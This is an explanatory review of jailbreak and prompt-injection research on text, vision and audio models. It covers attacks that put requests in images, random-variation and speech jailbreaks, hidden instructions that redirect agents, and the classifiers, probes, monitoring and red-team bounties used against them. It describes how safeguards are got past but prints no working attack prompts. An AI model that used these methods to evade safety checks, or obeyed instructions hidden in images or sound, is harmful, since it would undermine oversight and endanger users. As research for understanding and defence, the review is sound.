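FigStep did less well on OpenAI's commercial models. With GPT-4V, it succeeded on 34% of the 50 questions, compared with 18% when the questions were typed. With GPT-4o, it succeeded on 48%, compared with 28%. A modified version raised the success rate to 70% with GPT-4V and 62% with GPT-4o, although OpenAI had said it used a tool to detect harmful text in images. Gong and colleagues told OpenAI and the developers of three of the open models about the attack before submitting the paper.

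Cui and colleagues later tested FigStep on six open models, most of them newer, leaving out the three subjects that involve professional advice. It succeeded 63% of the time on average, compared with 37% without an attack, but on LLaVA-1.6 it lowered the rate from 80% to 48%. Putting a request in a picture can get around safety training, but it doesn't help an attacker when the model would answer the typed request anyway.

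### Filtering, cleaning and detection

Gong and colleagues tried three simple defences against FigStep, none of which worked well. A text-recognition program found the words in 89% of the pictures, but a model acting as a safety classifier flagged only 40% of the extracted texts as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30%. This may be partly because a request for legal or medical advice does not look harmful to a general-purpose filter.

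A standing instruction to check pictures for harmful text lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but left it at 92% on LLaVA. Adding visible random noise to the pictures helped even less, reducing the success rate by at most six percentage points. With the noise, each model also answered one or two fewer of 30 ordinary questions about images correctly.

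Cleaning the image works better against computed pixels, because the attack depends on fine detail. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to restore it. They tried three noise levels and measured the percentage of MiniGPT-4's answers that were toxic. With an ordinary picture, 35% were toxic.

| Limit on the attacker's changes | Toxic answers without cleaning | Toxic answers after cleaning |
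|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 54% | 38–50% |
| ε = 32/255 | 59% | 33–49% |
| ε = 64/255 | 67% | 30–39% |
| No limit | 66% | 31–34% |

Cleaning the images often brought toxicity back to about its ordinary level. It was least reliable against the image with the smallest changes, where two of the three noise levels still left the share of toxic outputs near 50%. Qi and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about the cleaning might design an image to survive it. Cleaning also wouldn't help much against FigStep if the restored picture remained readable.

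A detector can instead look for signs of an attack inside the model. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to estimate how unsafe an input appears at each layer of a model. A second program learned the usual pattern of these estimates for harmless inputs and flagged any input that departed from it. The researchers used no jailbreaks in training.

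They tested the detector on three open models against five published attacks, including Qi's. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing would give 0.5. Their detector scored at least 0.9997 in every case, while earlier detectors were erratic. On LLaVA, one earlier detector scored 1.00 against one attack and 0.06 against another, meaning it nearly always ranked the second attack as less suspicious than harmless inputs.

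The high score shows that the five attacks left clear traces, but it doesn't show how well the detector would work in ordinary use. The attacks are older than the detector, so nobody designed them to evade it. The score may also depend on which harmless examples were used, as it did for the detector of long conversations. Running the detector also requires access to the model's internal signals.

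Liang's result is also relevant to why pictures of text succeed. Gong and colleagues found that, in the last layer of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when shown as pictures. Liang and colleagues used signals from many layers and found that attacked inputs still looked less safe than harmless ones. They did not test FigStep, but the results suggest that a model's middle layers can contain some sign of harm even when the model does not refuse, much as researchers found with requests in rare languages.

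### Instructions hidden in images and sounds

In FigStep, the picture and the written message both serve the user's goal, whereas in a prompt injection the text in the picture conflicts with the user's request. Gong and colleagues call this conflict a "power struggle".

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) shows that images and sound recordings can both carry hidden instructions. It gives working examples against two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. The examples don't measure how often the attack would succeed against a commercial product.

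They also pointed out that a model without internet access is still at risk, because a user can deliver the attack unknowingly. For example, someone might receive a picture from a stranger and ask the model to describe it. Unlike a suspicious sentence in an email, instructions encoded in pixels are unreadable to the user.

The potential harm is greater when the model is an agent that can act on a computer. Many such agents work from screenshots, so an advertisement or product photo on a web page becomes part of their input. An injected instruction could lead to a purchase or a leaked file instead of a strange answer. *EnvInjection* (2025) presents an attack on web-browsing agents, and *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) examines stealthy audio injections against agents that accept several kinds of input.

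Results for text injections are a poor guide to the size of this risk. GPT-5 resisted most of the readable text injections in Hofer and colleagues' tests, but an instruction in a picture reaches a model through its image input, which safety training may cover less well. Research on images has also focused more on other goals. In the survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur, 14 of the 65 works mainly tried to take control of a model's behaviour, while 21 mainly tried to defeat its safety training and 20 to make its answers wrong.

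Defences against image jailbreaks only partly work against images that change what a model does. Text recognition can find visible words, but not commands encoded in subtle pixel changes. Cleaning the image may disrupt those changes but leave written instructions legible. Restricting the agent's access to sensitive tools works as well against injections in images and sound as it does against those in text, because it does not depend on detecting the instruction.

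## Random variation and speech: the Best-of-N experiments

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that makes small random changes to a forbidden request and sends the result to the model. If the model refuses, the program goes back to the original request and tries another set of changes. N is the number of tries. The method needs only black-box access. Unlike the programs that compute strings and images, it does not estimate which changes will help or build on earlier tries. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, discovered the method while red teaming models that accept speech.

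### Success rates in text, images and speech

The researchers used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They allowed up to 10,000 tries per request in text and 7,200 in images and speech. The images showed the request as written words, as FigStep's did, and people recorded the spoken versions. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers read every answer it marked as a success. They counted any answer with relevant information as a success, even if it was incomplete.

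| Model | Text, 100 tries | Text, 10,000 tries | Images, 7,200 tries | Speech, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 95% | 67% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 92% | 88% | – |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 78% | 33% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 64% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 50% | 25% | 59% |
| DiVA (open model) | – | – | – | 87% |

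A single plain request in text succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had switched off the Gemini models' optional safety filter, which an attacker could also do. They estimated that 100 tries on GPT-4o cost about $9, including the cost of the judge.

Repetition alone explains part of the rise. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) collected 100 answers to each unaltered request, and half of the requests succeeded according to their stricter judge. Hughes and colleagues had checked for this by sending unaltered requests 500 times. On the three models they highlight, random changes multiplied the success rate for text requests by 3.5 to 22.

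When the researchers resent the successful versions, the models gave a harmful answer only about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. The researchers also tried 480 random sets of changes to recordings on Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and none worked on more than 4% of the requests. The best sets they put together by hand worked on 5% with Flash and 8% with Pro. The method apparently works because varied inputs produce more varied answers, a few of them harmful, and not because it finds a weakness that an attacker can reuse.

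Circuit breaking, a training method meant to interrupt a model's internal processing when it begins a harmful answer, helped only partly. The attack succeeded on 52% of the requests against a small Llama model trained this way, compared with 94% against a similar model without it. The version of the study that Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) presented at the NeurIPS conference adds that Best-of-N also worked on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. According to the team's blog post *Best of N Jailbreaking*, they told other developers about the attack through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, before publishing.

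### The power law

Averaged over all the requests, the success rate roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

The law for many-shot jailbreaking has a similar form, but here N counts tries instead of examples in one prompt. The constant a sets the success rate of the first try, and b sets how quickly the overall success rate rises with more tries.

Suppose a is 3 and b is 0.3. With one try, the left side is 3, so the success rate is e^(−3), or about 5%. With 100 tries, the left side falls to 3 × 100^(−0.3), or 0.75, and the success rate rises to 47%. The table compares this curve with independent tries that have a 5% chance of success on every request.

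| Tries | Power law (a = 3, b = 0.3) | Independent tries at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 22% | 40% |
| 100 | 47% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 83% | over 99.9% |

The curve was slower even though the tries in the experiment were also independent. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that each request, taken alone, followed the formula for independent tries. The average rises more slowly because some requests are far harder to break than others. Suppose four requests have chances of 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% per try. Ten tries will almost certainly break the first, 100 the second, 1,000 the third and 10,000 the fourth, so each tenfold increase in tries breaks about one more request.

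Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that a power law requires the density of requests to be proportional to p^(b−1) when p, a request's chance of success per try, is close to zero. With b at 0.3, that density rises steeply towards zero, so some very hard requests always remain. Llama 3 8B's success rate rose faster than a power law because every request had succeeded within the limit on tries, leaving no very hard ones to slow the rise in the average.

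A developer can use a power law to estimate a persistent attacker's success rate without running every try. From the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues instead estimated how the chance of success per try varies between requests. With 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries to within 1.7 points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They also found that ranking attacks by their success on one try can give the wrong order for a persistent attacker. On GPT-4.1 mini, random changes had a lower success rate than another attack after one try but a higher one by the 15th.

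In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that b is constant. In his model, b grows slowly with the number of tries, so a power law fitted to a short test would underestimate the success rate of a long attack. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models that proved most vulnerable, though the team attributes this partly to its statistical method. Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly with a kind of random change that requires access to a model's internal numbers, so his result may not apply to large commercial models.

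### Rate limits and account monitoring

A rate limit caps how many prompts a user can send in a given time. It would stop an attack that needed thousands of tries, but it is less effective against Best-of-N, whose success rate rises fastest in the early tries. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded for 42% of harmful requests within 50 tries and 89% within 10,000. Cutting an attacker from 10,000 tries to 50 would therefore only about halve the success rate. An attacker could also wait for the limit to reset or open more accounts.

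Monitoring can do better because every failed try is a chance to notice the attacker. Suppose a detector has an independent 1% chance of flagging each altered request. The attacker then has a 37% chance of making 100 tries unnoticed and a 0.004% chance of making 1,000. In practice, a detector that misses one version of a request may miss many similar ones, so the attacker's chances are higher than these figures.

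A detector can also compare a user's requests with one another. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) distinguishes a stateless classifier, which judges each request alone, from a stateful one, which records earlier requests. A stateful classifier can recognise the hundredth variation of a request even if that variation looks harmless. But ordinary users also send similar requests, such as reworded questions, so the classifier must decide whether the whole group is harmful. As the title indicates, attackers can still get past at least one such design.

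Companies already monitor accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* prohibits attempts to get around its safeguards and describes automated systems that analyse what users write and how they behave, and OpenAI can revoke a user's access. Anthropic's *System trust reporting* lists 11.4 million accounts banned between January and June 2026, and 42,000 successful appeals. The total covers every kind of violation, so it does not show how many of those users were trying to jailbreak Claude. Monitoring and bans do not affect someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

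Checking each prompt with a separate model also worked well against Best-of-N. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, had a model assess each prompt several times for danger or manipulation. This blocked all of the original study's successful jailbreaks and 99.8% of those in a replication. Llama 3 8B was almost as effective a checker as Claude, although Best-of-N had jailbroken both. But the original attack kept prompts that jailbroke the target without testing them against a checker. An attacker who faced both could keep trying until a prompt got past both.

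### Jailbreaks through speech

Models that accept speech usually pass a recording through an audio encoder and a connector to the language model, much as vision-language models process images. An attacker can vary speech in more ways than text, because the same words can be spoken in different voices and tones.

In Hughes and colleagues' tests, changing one feature of a recording raised the success rate by at most about five percentage points. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, found much larger effects when they combined accents or languages with changes to the sound. The biggest increase was 57 points, on the model MERaLiON. Spoken attacks in several languages succeeded 3.1 times as often as text-only attacks. Some of the multilingual effect may come from the language rather than the sound, since translation also weakens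 refusals in text.

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, kept the words fixed and varied only the delivery, using six styles. Qwen2-Audio, an open model, complied with 4 of 95 requests in a neutral voice and 38 in the most effective style. At least one of the six styles succeeded for 44 requests on Qwen2-Audio and 15 on GPT-4o. Expressing the emotion in the wording instead of the voice succeeded for only 11 requests on Qwen2-Audio, which is good evidence that the sound itself mattered. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), which also held the words and the speaker constant, found that models' safety varied considerably with the emotion.

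*Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports the opposite for one authoritative tone. The success rate was below 10% on every model tested, and on GPT-4o it was 6%, the same as for plain speech. Qian and Li's higher figure for GPT-4o, 15 of 95 (16%), is compatible with this result because it counts the best of six styles. Delivery seems to matter much more on some models than on others.

An attacker with white-box access can also compute faint noise that changes a model's answer, much like the pixel changes used in image attacks. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, review several such attacks. Some use noise that people cannot hear, and others are designed to work even when played aloud in a room.

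### The encoder or the language model

Refusal seems to fail mainly in the language model. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) describes interventions on different parts of several models, which showed that the tendency to refuse depended most on the middle and later layers of the language model and hardly at all on the connector. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), researchers trained models further on harmless recordings without changing the encoder, and the refusal signal in the language model's late layers collapsed.

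*AEGIS* (2026) adds that during successful audio jailbreaks, the model's internal signals still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but its tendency to refuse does not rise. Other researchers found the same pattern for requests in rare languages.

But the encoder still matters. *SARSteer* (2025) suggests that the encoder processes sound so heavily that its output differs from what the language model receives for typed text. Hughes and colleagues found that remaking a successful recording, so that it sounded identical but had slightly different digital values, lowered its success rate on repeated tries from 14.6% to 9.7%. Such a difference can reach the language model only through the encoder. Most likely, the encoder passes on unfamiliar input and the language model then fails to refuse it, so retraining the encoder alone would probably not be enough.

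### Defences for audio models

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues tested two defences on ten open audio models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. The defences were VoiceShield, a classifier that screens the recording, and a system prompt instructing the model to be careful. The last two attacks in the table allowed up to 20 versions of each request, while the others allowed one.

| Spoken input | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
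|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Text jailbreak read aloud | 18% | 0.4% | 7% |
| Request inside a story | 38% | 16% | 10% |
| Request among harmless material | 17% | 15% | 9% |
| Varied voice or language | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Varied sound processing | 22% | 19% | 2% |
| *Harmless requests refused* | *17%* | *31%* | *46%* |

VoiceShield stopped most openly worded jailbreaks but hardly any that varied the voice or language. The defensive prompt worked better overall but led to refusals of nearly half of the harmless requests. The voice attack outperformed the story attack partly because it had more tries. Those extra tries also made it slower, at about 75 seconds per request compared with 12 for the story attack.

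Other defences act inside the model or on the sound. AEGIS detects any sign of danger that remains in the model's middle layers and switches on extra safety components in later ones, so it can leave alone requests that look harmless. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a method based on the finding that models' safety judgements depend partly on sound frequencies not needed for understanding speech. The method alters those frequencies to disrupt jailbreaks while keeping the speech intelligible. The survey warns that safety measures for audio models often cause needless refusals.

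### Newer models

Research on speech jailbreaks has lagged behind the release of new models. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues tested no commercial systems, and Qian and Li's July 2026 study still used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. More recent evidence comes from a different kind of test. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks, defined as techniques that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The search found many on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the last two have stronger safeguards, but Best-of-N does not need a universal jailbreak, because it succeeds if one version of one request works once.

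## Classifiers around the model: what they stop and what breaking them costs

A safety classifier can block a request or an answer even when a jailbreak gets the model to comply. Developers use classifiers mainly to keep models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, because making a weapon takes many steps and a person without the expertise would need reliable answers to many questions.

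### From written rules to training data

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to train classifiers from a set of written rules, which the company calls a constitution:

1. Anthropic lists the kinds of content to allow and to block. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.
2. Claude writes many prompts and answers of each kind.
3. Anthropic has some of these translated into other languages and others rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks.
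4. It trains one classifier to check users' prompts and another to check Claude's answers. Both also learn from a fixed set of harmless queries, so that they don't block too much.

The third step is meant to prevent mismatched generalisation by showing the classifiers the same harmful content in many forms. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

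Classifiers can still miss some threats. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier that the company Sangfor deployed in March 2026 after training it on about 200,000 examples. Between April and June, the researchers selected six threats that were getting past it. Three used unfamiliar wording, and three involved harmful subjects that the training had not covered.

### The 2025 tests

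Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for everyday use.

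Anthropic later tested a more practical version on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which is too few to rule out chance.

In February 2025, Anthropic tested the classifiers against people, who could adapt to them, unlike the prompts in the previous test. It invited the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four people passed all eight, all in the last two days of the seven-day challenge. Anthropic judged one of their four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total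 of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

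### Checking the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign by Anthropic researchers. In the older system, one classifier checked only the prompt and the other checked only the answer. The second classifier could therefore miss an answer that was clearly harmful when read with the prompt.

The researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt, then checks the prompt and answer together as the model writes, and can stop the answer partway through.

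To compare the systems, they paid red teamers to seek answers to eight questions about weapons, and counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the older system's vulnerabilities worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the exchange classifier's also worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

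The new classifier used a larger model to read the answers, which raised the computing cost by half.

### A cheap check before a costly one

To reduce computation, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to the large one, which decides whether to block it. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

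If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and a fraction f of exchanges goes on to the second check, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of exchanges to it. If c₂, the large classifier's compute per exchange, is 1, the average for the two together is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so any further large saving had to come from reducing the compute it used.

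Red teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to this two-stage system, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five was a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail. However, according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

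### Probes on the model's internal signals

The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. If a₁ to aₙ are those numbers for one token, the probe calculates

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

and converts the score into a probability of harm, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Training sets the weights w and the constant b.

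A probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that one on the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model.

One odd token could set off a false alarm, so in training the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, which corresponds to a 4% probability of harm, whereas the 8 alone would correspond to more than 99.9%.

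The researchers also had to handle harmful exchanges that begin innocently. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so if two exchanges open with the same words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score for the shared opening. They gave more weight to tokens the probe already scored as harmful, so it could still score the opening as harmless.

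On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier red teaming, a probe did almost as well as a separate classifier, though it flagged harmless science questions more often. The two made different mistakes, and combining them worked better than either alone. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a separate classifier. Whether an exchange is then blocked depends on a weighted average of their scores.

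| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

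Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The cost saving is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the tests found so few vulnerabilities. If the oldest and newest systems were equally secure and vulnerabilities turned up at random, a result at least this favourable to the newest would occur about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some tests.

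The researchers ran the final system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. They contrast this refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own figure for the older design is 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the false-alarm rate may be lower than 0.05%.

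Other developers are working on probes too. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) cites work on probes for Google's Gemini and the open model Kimi K3, as well as an OpenAI article on training similar classifiers.

### The quality lost to disguise

Getting past a classifier can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer.

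Guessing would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. Souly and colleagues had found a similar loss with older jailbreaks. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham's team because it suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

An answer with a lower score can still be harmful. Someone who can recognise and correct its errors may benefit from it, while a beginner would have trouble telling which parts to trust.

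### Expert time needed to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests developers' safeguards by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

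The comparison shows how much difference good safeguards can make, but two models are too few to establish a general trend. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the answers they produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Skilled attackers can therefore avoid most of the loss of accuracy that Cunningham's team measured.

Protection also varied by model and subject. Simple, widely known jailbreaks worked on some recent models, and a model that was well defended against biological misuse could be much easier to break on other subjects. AISI suggests that misuse may be easier to prevent in subjects with few innocent uses, because blocking them inconveniences fewer people.

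More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public red-teaming competition, scores on GPQA explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attacks. Panfilov and colleagues had found that stronger models were harder for automated attackers to break, but AISI attributes most of the variation to how much developers invest in defences.

Anthropic has given AISI and its US counterpart access to models during development. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers who could see the classifiers' scores found universal jailbreaks, and the company changed its safeguards in response.

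### The cost in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated what an attacker would have to spend. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's researchers randomly combined 67 known techniques to make 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer assembled another 500. In July 2026, they tested the models in the table on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it reached the 75% success rate mentioned earlier. The costs come from the technical report and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

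| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These figures estimate the cost of a search with FAR.AI's own tools, not the price of a jailbreak. An attacker starting from nothing would first have to build such tools, while an expert could choose better attacks than those picked at random.

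The $14,000 figure is a lower bound. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks does not mean none exist. If 0.3% of such attacks worked, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 1,000 did. A jailbreak can also matter without being universal in this sense, as Claude Fable 5 shows in the next section.

The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. On 600 human-labelled answers, the automatic judges counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If they missed jailbreaks at that rate throughout, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%.

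Newer versions did not always resist attacks better. FAR.AI's expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but they produced at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas.

FAR.AI argues that developers of the weaker models could close most of the gap by adopting defences that competitors already use. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* introduces the nonprofit's head, Adam Gleave, as having been pessimistic until recently about stopping determined attackers.

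### Attacks that adapt to the defence

FAR.AI left out attacks that search for a weakness by repeatedly testing a live model, so the $14,000 figure does not apply to an attacker who uses them. These attacks cost more to run, but FAR.AI's researchers acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a study from October 2025, tested 12 published defences and found that attackers who adapted to each one could get past most of them. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

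Anthropic has since built its own automated attacker, called Anvil. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to match all its bounty participants collectively by January 2027, and had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. It declared the goal met in October.

Anthropic compared Anvil with the best human entries to bounties held between April and September 2026. The comparison covered eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers in commercial use, or 24 combinations. Anvil won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

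智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report on Anvil, describes a bounty in which human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Beating the best human entry therefore does not always mean that Anvil found a severe jailbreak.

Still, the results make hours of human effort a less reliable measure of security. A classifier that withstands human attackers for weeks may withstand a capable automated attacker for only a day or two. An outsider would face obstacles that Anthropic's own team did not, such as account bans for repeated attempts. Defenders can use the same tools. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil as a system that designs better safeguards as well as searching for jailbreaks.

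### Open-weight models

These measurements mostly concern closed models, which run on the developer's computers. If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who runs the model can switch off the classifiers and fine-tune away its refusals.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but that simple jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, whereas Claude Opus 4 lost more of its ability under the two disguises. This is consistent with classifiers causing some of that loss by forcing attackers to hide what they are doing.

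Struppek and colleagues ran these tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added more protection, so open weights alone don't explain the low resistance. But a company can fix its online service, while copies that people have already downloaded stay vulnerable.

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has less to reveal. AISI cites early evidence that this can prevent harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how precisely it works in practice.

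AISI argues that even if open models cannot be secured, strong safeguards on the leading closed models give governments and companies time to prepare for the misuse that will become possible once others have equally capable models. That will happen eventually, because reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper over time.

### People the classifiers do not check

Some security professionals are exempt from classifiers because they need help that a classifier might block. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic was expanding a programme that gives vetted professionals access to its most powerful models with fewer safeguards. Protection against misuse by these users then depends on how well they are vetted.

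Other exemptions have gone wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an Anthropic report on about 50,000 contract workers who used Claude without its bioweapon classifiers. An internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have been hired before April 2026.

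An earlier safety plan from Anthropic lists classifiers alongside access controls, review of past conversations, bug bounties, threat intelligence and rapid repairs. In the contractors' case, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled part of the conversation review, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer.

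## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and the scoring of severity

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a commercial AI model, because of a reported jailbreak. The model's safeguards held up well in FAR.AI's test the following month. In the dispute that followed the restriction, the two sides disagreed about how much harm the jailbreak made possible, which an attack success rate could not settle.

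### From release to recall in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

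Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

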